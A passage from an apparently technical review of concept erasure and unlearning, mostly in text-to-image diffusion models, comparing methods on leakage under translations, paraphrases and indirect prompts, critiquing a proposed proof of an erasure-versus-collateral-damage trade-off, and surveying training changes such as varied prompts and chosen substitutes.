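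According to earlier work, the early layers of a multilingual model process the words of a particular language, the middle layers represent concepts in a form that languages share, and the late layers turn the result back into words. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning and found that the shared representation stayed largely intact, while most of the change was in the later layers. If so, the model still connects the question to the fact but no longer produces the answer.

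To test this, they computed the typical difference between a model's activations before and after unlearning and used it to correct the activations as the model answered. This recovered about 50% of the unlearnt knowledge in Qwen and 90% in a second model, Gemma, across languages. One correction can hardly contain dozens of answers, so they must have come largely from the unlearnt model's own weights. This is stronger evidence of latent knowledge than most of the image tests provide. But the main training method rewarded the model for saying "I don't know", and a learnt refusal is probably easier to reverse than other kinds of unlearning.

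### From text to pictures

The results for language models can't be applied directly to image generators. A language model that receives a question in Turkish usually has to answer in Turkish too, but a picture of a horse is the same in every language. The closest match in Skow and colleagues' experiments is the case where only the question changes language. Removal averaged 91% to 96% in that case, compared with 63.5% for RMU when the answer changed language too. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues found most of the change in the late layers that turn a concept into Turkish or Chinese words, and image generators have no such layers.

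The idea of a shared representation does apply to the text encoder, the part of the generator that reads the prompt. If the encoder gives "horse" and "caballo" similar vectors, an edit to the cross-attention matrices, which take those vectors as input, should affect both words. This would explain how OPSD-Erase could be trained in English and still work on Chinese prompts. It doesn't explain why the ESD-style edit on the same generator did so much worse, so the encoder can't be the full explanation. An editor could also use COVER's measure to compare the encoder's vectors for harmless translated captions, then add training prompts in the languages furthest from English.

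The language models had also learnt a few invented facts in a single language shortly before unlearning. An image generator learns what a horse looks like from a huge number of captioned pictures, perhaps with captions in several languages. Knowledge learnt in several languages may be harder to remove by unlearning in only one of them.

The image tests leave out most of the conditions that caused problems in language models. HUB's five languages all use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training text. Zheng and colleagues add Chinese but don't report separate results for it. Neither test includes a low-resource language, another non-Latin script such as Arabic or Devanagari, or a language spelled in an unfamiliar script, as in the Hindi example. Prompts mix languages only where a translation happens to keep an English name. An English sentence with one foreign noun, such as "a caballo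 beside a church", could be more revealing. The generator would handle the rest of the scene normally, and the only unfamiliar word would be the one the edit might miss.

An experiment modelled on the invented authors could cover these cases and supply the missing control. A researcher could fine-tune a multilingual generator on pictures of an invented animal, with captions that give it one made-up name in English and another in Hindi. A second copy would be trained on the same data without the animal. After erasing the English name from the first copy, the researcher could prompt both copies with the Hindi name. Only the first copy was trained on pictures with that name, so if it still drew the animal, it would have to be using knowledge that the erasure didn't remove.

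## Can leakage be stopped without damaging related concepts?

Existing methods rarely stop leakage without damaging related concepts, so a model that no longer draws horses may also struggle to draw donkeys. In a comparison of thirteen erasure methods, none removed the target from more than 90% of images generated with direct prompts while keeping more than 80% of the model's success with related concepts. The same study includes a proof that some damage is unavoidable, but the proof has a gap, and some methods both leak less and do less damage than others.

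### Thirteen methods and five targets

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) erased horses, dogs, cats, bears and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested each modified model with direct prompts, indirect prompts, prompts for related concepts ("neighbours") and prompts for unrelated things such as cactuses. Unlike the visual descriptions in EMMA, the indirect prompts used words that often accompany the target in image captions, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse. CLIP gave each image one of 65 labels.

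The table shows averages over the five targets, in percent. "Erased" is the share of direct-prompt images that CLIP did not label as the target, and "indirect recovery" is the occurrence rate on indirect prompts. The last two columns show each erased model's accuracy on other concepts as a percentage of the unedited model's. SEOT adjusts the prompt's vectors during sampling.

| Method | Erased | Indirect recovery | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
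|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 17.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SAeUron (no castle) | 78.4 | 27.6 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 12.8 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
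| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 98.5 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

STEREO's 98.5 is the average of its five published results, although the paper's summary gives 99.8. The other two methods, CPE and TRUST, include steps to protect concepts that should stay. CPE erased 99.6% and preserved 71.9% of neighbours, while TRUST erased 94.2% and preserved 76.4%. TRUST missed the 80% threshold for preservation by less than four points, so the finding that no method passes both thresholds depends partly on where Wang and colleagues set them.

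Some methods avoided the steep trade-off seen between SEOT and STEREO. Relative leakage on indirect prompts was 0.42 for SEOT and 0.06 for STEREO, but STEREO lost more than four fifths of the neighbouring concepts. Safe Latent Diffusion and RECE both leaked less than STEREO and preserved more than three times as many neighbours. UCE leaked less than half as much as SEOT and preserved slightly more neighbours. Unlike Safe Latent Diffusion, RECE and UCE change the model's weights, so users can't simply switch them off.

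Leakage also varies widely between targets, which the averages don't show. The unedited model drew a cat from 96% of the indirect prompts for cats but a castle from only 9.5% of those for castles, so castle leakage would be low under any method. For dogs, SEOT's rate of 30% was no lower than the unedited model's 27%. UCE's five rates average 10.5% with a standard deviation of 23.4 points, which is possible only if nearly all the leakage comes from one target.

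### How much do concepts overlap inside the model?

Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to entanglement, the overlap between the model's activations for the target and those for related concepts. To measure it, they record the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network, halfway through sampling, and average it over the image to get a vector $\Phi(p)$ for each prompt $p$. The activation region $R_c$ of a concept $c$ is the set of these vectors for all prompts whose images show $c$. The enlarged region $R_c^{(\rho)}$ also includes every point within a distance $\rho$ of $R_c$.

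The entanglement coefficient of a target $u$ is the share of its enlarged region that other concepts' regions also cover:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\Bigl(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c^{(\rho)}\Bigr)}{\mathrm{vol}\bigl(R_u^{(\rho)}\bigr)} .$$

A value of 0 means the target shares no space with anything else, and 1 means it has no space of its own.

Nobody can compute such volumes in a space with so many dimensions, so the researchers estimate $\kappa$ from samples. They run the same 50 prompt templates for each concept, changing only the concept's name. Of ten candidate concepts, they keep as neighbours those whose average vector is close to the target's. The estimate is the share of the target's 50 vectors that lie near at least one neighbour's vector. Two vectors count as near if they are no further apart than two of the target's own vectors typically are. For horses, 78%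 of the vectors lie near a mare vector and 30% near a zebra vector. With all seven neighbours included, the share is 81%.

The estimates are 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog, but they vary with the layer and sampling step the researchers use. Castle's estimate is 0.77 after 10 of the 50 steps, almost the same as cat's at that point, and 0.20 after 40 steps. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on the ranking of the concepts, which changes much less between layers and steps than the values do.

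One of their stability checks can't be right as published. They report that castle's estimate stays at 0.27 when a stricter rule leaves castle with one neighbour, but also that no single one of its six neighbours covers more than 12% of its vectors. The estimate with one neighbour should therefore be at most 0.12.

### The bound and its proof

The main theorem states that

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L} .$$

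Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the erased model draws the target, so a perfect erasure has $\varepsilon = 0$. The constant $\gamma$ represents collateral damage, as an upper limit on the average distance the edit moves activations for other concepts' prompts. The constant $L$ limits how quickly pictures can change as activations move, so if two activations are a distance $d$ apart, their probabilities of producing the target differ by at most $Ld$.

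To estimate $L$, Wang and colleagues made small and large changes to prompts, such as replacing "horse" with "stallion" or "castle". The probability never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. With the indirect recovery rate of 7.5% as a proxy for $\varepsilon$, the bound for STEREO's erasure of horses is $0.81 \times 0.925 / 0.174 \approx 4.3$ units.

The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse before the edit. The probability of a horse must fall from 1 to at most $\varepsilon$. Since it can change by no more than $L$ times the distance moved, the activation must move by at least

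$$\Delta = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{L} .$$

The next step of the proof covers prompts for other concepts, such as donkeys. The regions for these concepts overlap with a share $\kappa$ of the horse region. The proof assumes that at least a share $\kappa$ of the other concepts' prompts also fall inside the overlap, and that every activation there must also move by at least $\Delta$.

The bound then follows from averaging over the prompts. If a share $\kappa$ of them move by at least $\Delta$ and the others move by zero or more, the average movement is at least $\kappa\Delta$. Therefore, if $\kappa$ is above zero, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ can't both be zero. The theorem doesn't depend on how the edit works, so it would apply to every method, including future ones.

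### Does the proof hold?

The coefficient $\kappa$ is the fraction of the horse region that overlaps with other concepts, but the proof requires the fraction of the other concepts' prompts that fall in that overlap. Suppose the horse region has a volume of 1, of which 0.8 overlaps with other concepts, and the other concepts together fill a volume of 100. If their prompts are spread evenly, only 0.8% of them fall in the overlap, not 80%. The appendix assumes the two fractions are equal and says that this holds when activations are spread roughly evenly, but the example shows that even spreading isn't enough.

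The paper's measurements make the assumption doubtful. When STEREO erased horses, activations for ponies, donkeys and deer moved by about 9.0 units, while those for castles and cars moved by 2.1. Most things a generator can draw are no closer to a horse than a car is, so an average over all of them should be near 2.1, less than half of the supposed minimum of 4.3. The theorem could still hold if the true $L$ is larger than the measured one, or if some untested prompt brings horses back much more often. But the claim is more believable if the average covers only close neighbours.

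A more serious problem is the assumption that donkey prompts have to move because horse prompts do. Suppose activations lie on a line, with horse prompts at 0 and donkey prompts at 10, and the probability of drawing a horse falls evenly from 1 to 0 between them, so $L = 0.1$. With $\rho = 20$, the horse region runs from −20 to 20 and the donkey region from −10 to 30, so $\kappa = 0.75$. For a perfect erasure, the theorem requires the donkey prompts to move by at least $0.75/0.1 = 7.5$.

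An editor can do better by sending every horse prompt to 10 and leaving the donkey prompts alone. The model then draws a donkey for both, and the donkey prompts work exactly as before. Wang and colleagues exclude this case by extending the minimum movement from the horse prompts to everything within $\rho$ "by continuity". But the movement can shrink continuously from 10 at the horse to 0 at the donkey. The impossibility result therefore doesn't follow without an extra assumption that neighbours move too, which is close to what the theorem is meant to prove.

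A real network may not allow such a precise edit, because it uses many of the same weights to represent horses and donkeys. In the experiments, related concepts changed more than unrelated ones. The evidence for a trade-off therefore comes from those experiments, not the proof.

Even a correct bound on movement wouldn't be a bound on visible damage. The constant $L$ limits how much a picture can change for a given movement, but a large movement may change nothing that a viewer would notice. When dogs were erased, ESD moved the neighbours' activations almost as far as STEREO did (235 units against 257, measured in a later layer and on a larger scale), yet it preserved 93.5% of the neighbours and STEREO preserved 1.8%. For castles, ESD moved them further than STEREO did (128 units against 76) and still preserved 83% of the neighbours, compared with STEREO's 32%.

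### A prediction or a consistency check?

Wang and colleagues present STEREO's movements as a direct test of the bound. If a method sits exactly at the minimum, then rearranging the formula as

$$L = \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\text{average movement of neighbours}}$$

should give the same $L$ for every target. For STEREO the five values lie between 0.0032 and 0.0035. Those of the other four methods vary more, by 24% to 57%.

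This calculation takes $L$ from the same movements that the bound is supposed to predict. It can show that movement is proportional to $\kappa$, a useful consistency check, but it can't show that STEREO reaches the minimum. To show that, the researchers would have to measure $L$ separately in the same layer, calculate the minimum and compare it with the movement. Their separate measurement of $L$, 0.174, is about 50 times the value calculated from the movements, but it comes from a different layer and from averaged activations, so comparing the two values can't show whether STEREO reaches the minimum.

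The proportionality also depends on little data. The four animals have almost the same coefficient, so the fit mostly reflects one comparison, in which the animals have about three times the castle's overlap and movement. The overlap comes from the middle of the network, whereas the movement comes from a later layer. For that later layer, the paper also lists overlaps of 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat, 0.61 for horse, 0.76 for dog and 0.91 for bear. The close agreement disappears with these numbers, because $L$ then ranges from 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle.

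### Are puppies neighbours of dogs?

Wang and colleagues call STEREO's erasure of dogs the most severe trade-off in their study. The edited model drew no dogs from direct prompts and drew them in only 1% of images from indirect ones, but preservation of neighbouring concepts was only 1.8%. Those concepts were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs.

Saha and colleagues would count an erasure of "dog" as failed if the model could still generate labradors. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) lists puppy, beagle and poodle among the wordings that should stop working once "dog" is erased, and wolf, fox and jackal among the animals the model should still generate. By that standard, STEREO worked as intended, and ESD's 93.5% is leakage.

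The scoring can also miss leakage, because CLIP's 65 labels include "labrador" and "beagle". If an erased model generates a perfect labrador for the prompt "a dog", the image can count as a successful erasure. The researchers checked the classifier on pictures of the five targets, which look nothing like one another, so the check doesn't show how often the classifier mistakes one kind of dog for another.

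The table gives the number of neighbours that are, in ordinary usage, examples of the target.

| Target | Entanglement | Neighbours | Examples of the target | Preserved by STEREO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 5 of 5 | 1.8 |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda, polar bear, cub, koala | 4 of 5 | 13.8 |
| Horse | 0.81 | Pony, mare, stallion, foal, donkey, zebra, mule | 4 of 7 | 14.7 |
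| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 1 of 5 | 27.6 |
| Castle | 0.27 | Fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 0 of 6 | 32.0 |

STEREO's preservation of neighbouring concepts falls steadily as entanglement rises, which Wang and colleagues take as support for their theory. But it also falls, just as steadily, as more of the neighbours are examples of the target. A model that had learnt not to draw any dogs, bears or horses would produce much the same pattern.

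Five further targets (snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car) help to separate the two explanations because most of their neighbours are examples of the target, such as cobras for snake and sedans for car. Entanglement still ranges from 0.37 for snake to 0.83 for car, but preservation, averaged over four methods, fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% across that range. The order matches the theory, but the effect is small when the kind of neighbour stays roughly the same.

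STEREO also substantially damaged concepts that are clearly not examples of the target. The four neighbours of "cat" other than kittens, including tigers and cheetahs, kept at most 34.5% on average, a figure that assumes STEREO removed every kitten. When it erased castles, it also lost two thirds of the palaces, cathedrals and other buildings, although "castle" had by far the lowest entanglement. This is consistent with the theory, which sets only a minimum for the damage. SEOT preserved 98.2% of the same buildings while erasing 98% of the castles.

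### Similar animals, similar artists and pairs

EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts by Amara and colleagues, distinguishes concepts that should disappear from those that should stay. The researchers applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how often CLIP recognised the requested concept. The table gives these rates in percent. The first three columns of numbers are for ten erased animals. The last two are for artists with styles similar to the erased artist's, and for concepts often paired with the erased one, such as moon with sun.

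| Model | Erased animal | Its other names and kinds | Similar animals | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

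UCE did the least damage and leaked the most, which is consistent with a trade-off. The other four methods did almost equal damage to similar animals, but their leakage under other names and kinds ranged from 20.0% to 50.5%. ESD therefore leaked more without protecting similar animals any better. Receler did more damage to artists' styles, keeping only a third of the similar ones.

Damage to paired concepts is harder to explain by appearance. Erasing locks cut the share of recognisable keys from 98% to 83% with UCE, 50% with MACE and 30% with Receler. Erasing the sun cut the share of recognisable moons from 73% to 70%, 51% and 36% with the same methods, respectively. A key looks little like a lock, but the two often appear together in captions and pictures, so an edit may spread through shared contexts as well as shared shapes.

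A classifier can also miss damage to concepts it still recognises. Amara and colleagues showed 11 people 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that were meant to stay, one from the unedited model and one from the model edited with UCE. The participants mostly preferred the unedited model's pictures for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them. After UCE erased cats, the score for pictures of similar animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4 on an automatic rating where higher scores mean fewer flaws.

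Erasure damaged unrelated concepts far less. In the benchmark's detailed results for cats, goats and seals, all five methods still produced a recognisable house or hot-air balloon every time. Many other studies check for damage with everyday captions from the COCO dataset. *Beyond Text Prompts* points out that most of these captions have little to do with the erased concept, so this check can miss damage to the concepts most at risk.

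The benchmark also includes an attempt to protect related concepts directly. When erasing cats, the researchers added similar animals, such as tigers and panthers, one at a time to the list of concepts to preserve. Images of the similar animals improved, though not to their original quality, and cats gradually reappeared. Because only the list changed, this is closer to a test of cause and effect than a comparison between methods is. But the paper shows these results through example pictures and gives no rates.

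### Colours, positions and numbers

Erasing a concept can also harm a model's ability to put a scene together. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had been edited to prevent explicit images, using harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The table shows the change from the unedited model's score on one of their two benchmarks.

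| Ability | Unedited score | Mean change (%) | Median change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving objects the right colour | 0.357 | −29.4 | −15.2 |
| Giving objects the right texture | 0.397 | −26.0 | −13.7 |
| Placing objects left, right, above or below | 0.117 | −41.4 | −31.2 |
| Drawing the right number of objects | 0.449 | −22.9 | −4.6 |

The means are much worse than the medians because four models (AdvUnlearn, SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff) lost more than a third of their overall score. The typical loss for counting was small. Placement scores fell the most by either measure, but the unedited model was already bad at placement, so the median loss of 31% is a drop of less than 0.04 in the score.

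On a second benchmark, run on fewer of the models, the average score fell by 19.5% for single objects and 36.8% for two objects together. So an edited model can draw a dog and a banana separately but fail to draw them together.

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong erasure often weakens these abilities, but their results include large exceptions. Six models removed the unwanted content for all 200 prompts in the erasure test, and their average loss across all abilities ranged from 2.8% for a version of ResAlign to 83.7% for EraseDiff. ACE removed it for 99.5% of the prompts and matched the unedited model's average score, with gains in texture and shape offsetting a 31% drop in placement. MACE removed it for 89.5%, fewer than ACE, and its average score fell by 16.6%.

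A model that passes 200 prompts may still leak under other wordings, so ACE hasn't shown that leakage and damage can both be zero. But much of the damage in this study was clearly avoidable, since other methods erased as much without it.

### Choosing what the model draws instead

The imaginary edit that turned horses into donkeys worked by replacing the target with its nearest relative. Real experiments also suggest that the choice of substitute matters. Bui and colleagues erased the same concepts with seven different substitutes, including synonyms, related concepts, unrelated ones and an empty prompt. In all five groups of concepts they tested, other concepts were damaged least when the substitute was closely related to the target. Unrelated substitutes did about as much damage as an empty prompt.

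In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same erasure method on ten concepts and changed only the substitute. Substitutes that overlapped with the target did little damage but left more of the target in place. Distant substitutes erased more of the target but did the most damage, especially to nearby concepts. Siblings, which belong to the same category as the target but lack its defining features, gave the best balance.

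Newer methods can erase a concept more thoroughly while doing less damage to related ones. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that its method, CARE, removed more of Snoopy than an earlier method, AdaVD, and caused smaller changes in pictures of all five other concepts it checked, including Mickey Mouse and dogs. When CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, it did better than AdaVD on Snoopy but worse on Mickey Mouse. OPSD-Erase, from Zheng and colleagues, could be another example if it preserves animals related to the erased cat as reliably as it keeps the cat from returning. Some damage may still be unavoidable, but these results show that earlier methods did more than necessary.

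### Newer generators and other kinds of concept

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Wang and colleagues also used ESD to erase three targets from Stable Diffusion XL. The model preserved 90.9% of the neighbours of cat (entanglement estimate 0.65), 85.0% for castle (0.72) and 77.1% for dog (0.92). Preservation fell as entanglement rose, as the theory predicts, but three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Castle's estimate was also far higher than the 0.27 on the older model, so an editor would have to measure entanglement again for each generator.

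ESD did more damage on FLUX, where it preserved only 36% to 41% of the neighbours of dog, cat and castle, compared with at least 95% of unrelated concepts. Nobody can yet say whether entanglement predicts how badly related concepts are damaged on FLUX. The model has no separate cross-attention layers like those originally used to measure entanglement, and the substitute measure gave nearly complete overlap even between airplanes and teapots.

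Overlap between text vectors doesn't easily explain the damage either. Wang and colleagues applied their measure to the vectors from T5, a text encoder that FLUX uses, and found no overlap for any of the five targets. In Stable Diffusion XL's CLIP vectors, nine of ten concepts overlapped completely. If the damage came mainly from overlapping text vectors, FLUX should have had less of it than Stable Diffusion XL, but it had more. The two models differ in many other ways, including which weights ESD trained, so this is only weak evidence that the problem lies in the image network.

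The entanglement measurements cover only objects and animals, not artists' styles. In EraseBench, every method did proportionally more damage to artists' styles than to similar animals or paired concepts.

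## Which changes to training make erasure hold across wordings?

Erasure holds across more wordings when training uses many prompts instead of a single name, redirects the concept to a closely related one, or uses the half-finished images that the edited model itself produces. A method that combines all three removed ten everyday objects from one model with little loss of general ability. But nearly all the tests use prompts that name the concept. When prompts described a character without naming him, training on more prompts made three of five erasure methods worse.

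### An early attempt: Receler

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) aims to make erasure withstand paraphrase without collecting more prompts, using only the concept's name. Training leaves the original network unchanged and adjusts a small "eraser" added after each cross-attention layer. The erasers add 0.37% to the size of the denoising network. They learn the same target as ESD, which points away from the concept. Training alternates between improving the erasers and finding inputs on which they still fail. It also penalizes changes to regions of the picture with low attention scores for the concept's name.

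ChatGPT wrote 50 varied prompts for each of ten classes, such as airplane and cat. Some don't name the class, such as an airplane prompt that describes a stealth bomber over a desert. The unedited model drew the class in 87.9% of images from these prompts, compared with 39.9% after ESD, 42.4% after UCE and 17.6% after Receler. Relative leakage was therefore 0.45, 0.48 and 0.20. The methods differed much less on direct prompts, at 17.1% for both ESD and UCE and 14.9% for Receler. Receler's results also varied widely between classes, with cats appearing in 0.7% of images from the varied prompts and cars in 62.0%.

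Huang and colleagues also tested the parts separately. With the eraser alone, the erased concept leaked into 34.9% of images. Training on the eraser's failures lowered this to 20.9%, the penalty alone lowered it to 26.3%, and the two together lowered it to 17.6%. The penalty's effect is surprising because it was meant to protect the rest of the picture. For objects, the study checked for damage only on the other nine classes, so it couldn't reveal the kind of harm to closely related concepts that EraseBench later measured.

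### One name in many contexts

In Diversified Unlearning, the editor writes varied training prompts. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) first added random noise to the text vectors for "a photo of Church". The unedited model drew a recognisable church in 86% of images without noise, 75% at a noise ratio of 0.3 and 38% at 0.5. A region of vectors around the name therefore produces churches, and an edit fitted to one point could miss much of that region.

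Their method asks a language model for everyday contexts in which the concept might appear. Each training example then pairs two prompts that share a context, such as "a horse beside a church" and "an animal beside a church". With $\theta^*$ for the unedited weights, training minimises

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\text{context} + \text{target}) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(\text{context} + \text{substitute}) \rVert^2 .$$

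Because the church is on both sides, the loss gives the model no reason to remove it.

In a comparison on ESD, varying the prompts improved erasure, and the pairing prevented most of the resulting damage to other objects. Pham and colleagues erased five objects at once, including churches and parachutes, and measured how often a classifier's top label was the erased object. Training on the names alone left a rate of 10.9%. Varied prompts without the pairing reduced it to 1.3%, but the model then drew five other objects recognisably in only 35.0% of images, down from 47.0% with names alone and 82.4% before any edit. With the pairing added, the erased objects appeared in 4.6% of images and the others in 73.0%.

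*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) also uses a language model to vary the training prompts, with about ten rules for changing their vocabulary, syntax or context.

UCE needs a different version because it edits matrices directly, without using images. Pham and colleagues replace each vector $v$ of the name with $0.999v + 0.001u$, where $u$ comes from a related phrase, such as "a man" for an actor, and add those phrases to the list to preserve. The meaning of the phrases seems to matter little. In an edit that erased ten celebrities, using random numbers instead of the phrases left the erased faces about as hard to recognise and improved the images of other celebrities.

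Pham and colleagues compared the original and diversified versions of five erasure methods on five kinds of concept. This gave 50 comparisons, half for erasure and half for preservation. The diversified versions won 37, tied 6 and lost 7. A version won if it did better on most of the measures, however small the difference. For example, the diversified version of UCE won on preserving other celebrities, although the score for whether they still looked like themselves fell from 31.4 to 24.4 out of 100.

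The results for each wording are more informative than the count of wins. The first four columns of numbers below give, for the five objects, the percentage of images in which the erased object was among the classifier's five most likely labels. The last two give a vision-language model's rating, out of 100, of how much the image resembled Mario, the video game character. The prompt described him by his red hat, moustache, blue overalls and Nintendo setting. AP searches for concepts to protect during training, and AGE, described below, chooses the substitute automatically.

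| Method | Name alone, original | Name alone, diversified | Name in a scene, original | Name in a scene, diversified | Mario described, original | Mario described, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 13.6 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| ESD | 6.6 | 30.8 | 29.1 | 14.7 | 48.5 | 59.1 |
| AP | 3.4 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 12.9 | 38.1 | 33.8 |
| AGE | 18.6 | 3.8 | 39.7 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 9.4 |

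Diversified training, whose prompts always put the object in a scene, improved erasure for every method when the test prompt also described a scene. For ESD and AP, it made erasure much worse when the name stood alone, probably because training no longer included the bare name. Adding the bare name to the training prompts might fix this.

The training prompts all contain the name, and the results for prompts that describe Mario instead of naming him suggest that this is a serious limit. With the description, resemblance rose for UCE, ESD and a fifth method, ACE, which went from 1.4 to 5.3. It fell only for AP and AGE. The test is narrow because it uses one character and one basic description that lists nearly everything about him. Pham and colleagues also give no score for the unedited model, so leakage relative to that model is unknown.

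They suggest that their training removes concepts rather than teaching the model to avoid them, and they tested this with the extra-noise probe from Lu and colleagues. For ten erased celebrities, ESD's resemblance score was 11.8 on ordinary prompts and 28.2 with the noise. With diversified training, the scores were 5.5 and 11.8. The faces came back less often, but the noise still about doubled the score, as one would expect if the model were avoiding them. For objects, diversified training lowered the rate under noise from 55.6% to 41.6% for ESD but raised it from 35.2% to 38.0% for AP. These results are weak support for removal. The study has no control model that never learnt the concepts, and its object tests don't include close relatives of the erased objects among those to keep, which were things like golf balls and chain saws.

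### What should take the concept's place?

An editor who erases "garbage truck" by redirecting it to another concept must choose that target concept. To test this choice, Bui and colleagues used 25 image classes in five groups: dog breeds, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one class at a time and measured the change in all 25, with 500 images for each. The damage fell mainly on closely related classes, which is consistent with entanglement. Bell cotes and oboes were exceptions. Almost any edit damaged them, and even the unedited model drew them only about 60% of the time.

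Closely related substitutes did the least damage, as the previous section noted, but synonyms also erased the least, because a waste collection vehicle is still a garbage truck. Bui and colleagues therefore designed Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE) to look during training for close relatives that aren't synonyms, such as "moving van". With $c_e$ for the concept to erase and $c_t$ for the substitute, it solves

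$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{c_t}\Bigl[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_t)\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

The inner search picks the substitute with the largest total of the two terms. The first term is small for synonyms, which rules them out. The second is large for concepts the edit is already disturbing, which tend to be closely related to the erased concept. The outer step then trains the model to draw the substitute when prompted for the erased concept, and to keep drawing the substitute properly under its own name.

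The search's choice depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the two terms are 0.1 and 0.9 for "waste collection vehicle", 0.6 and 0.7 for "moving van", and 1.0 and 0.1 for "oboe". With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 1.0, 1.3 and 1.1, so the search picks "moving van", which has the highest total. It picks "oboe" with $\lambda = 0.2$ and the synonym, "waste collection vehicle", with $\lambda = 5$. In practice AGE searches over weighted mixtures of a few words, not single words.

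The comparison of substitutes used only class names as prompts, so it didn't test other wordings, but Pham and colleagues partly did. On the same five erased objects, AGE kept more of the other objects than any other method they ran, at 77.2%, but it also leaked the most. When the name appeared in a scene, a classifier listed the erased object among its top five labels for 39.7% of images. The scoring may account for part of that, since a classifier could well include "garbage truck" in its five guesses for a moving van. Even so, a well-chosen substitute didn't make an edit trained on bare names hold in new sentences. Adding varied prompts to training cut the leakage to 4.8%, but it also reduced the share of other objects kept to 57.4%.

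In *SELECT*, Zhang and colleagues choose the substitute before training and take the wording of prompts into account. They start from the problem that scenes can revive a concept, as a jockey can revive a horse. A language model first proposes siblings of the target, such as other farm animals for a horse. BERT, a model that fills in missing words, then estimates how strongly each candidate $a$ evokes the words associated with the target $c$:

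$$U(a, c) = \frac{\text{average probability of the target's associated words, given } a}{\text{average probability of the same words, given } c} .$$

Suppose "horse" gives words like "saddle" and "stable" an average probability of 0.10, "donkey" gives them 0.06 and "cow" 0.01. Donkey then scores 0.6 and cow 0.1, and cow is the safer choice because a prompt about saddles is less likely to lead back to a horse. Among the low-scoring candidates, SELECT takes the one that reads most naturally in the target's place, as judged again by a language model. The two criteria can conflict, since "a girl riding a donkey" sounds more natural than "a girl riding a cow". The best remaining siblings go on a list of concepts to preserve.

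Zhang and colleagues added SELECT to SPEED, an erasure method that, like UCE, solves for its edit directly. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP recognised, averaged over nine targets, including cats, bananas and garbage trucks. The fixed general substitutes were words such as "sky" and "ground".

| Substitute | Erased object | Its synonyms and variants | Close neighbours | Random other concepts |
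|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9 | 49.5 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| Fixed general word | 35.6 | 44.1 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| SELECT | 0.5 | 7.6 | 92.5 | 97.0 |

This is good evidence that the substitute affects leakage under other names, and the study measures close neighbours, which the other studies of training often leave out. But the starting point was weak, because SPEED with an empty prompt as the substitute still drew dogs in 97.5% of images after trying to erase them. SELECT added less to MACE, which already works. When MACE erased 100 celebrities, SELECT lowered the share still recognised from 2.5% to 1.6%, but it also lowered recognition of the celebrities MACE was meant to keep from 79.0% to 76.9%.

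The main comparison also changes both the substitute and the list of preserved siblings, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The neighbours' scores would be inflated if some of those neighbours were on the list. SELECT's first criterion is meant to stop scenes from reviving a concept, but the table covers only names, synonyms and variants, with no measured rate for scenes or descriptions.

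Zhang and colleagues also studied why some targets are more sensitive to the choice of substitute. They copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an erased model into the unedited one and recorded how much of the erasure each layer produced. If $p_i$ is the share due to layer $i$, the spread over the 16 layers is

$$D = \frac{1}{16}\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr),$$

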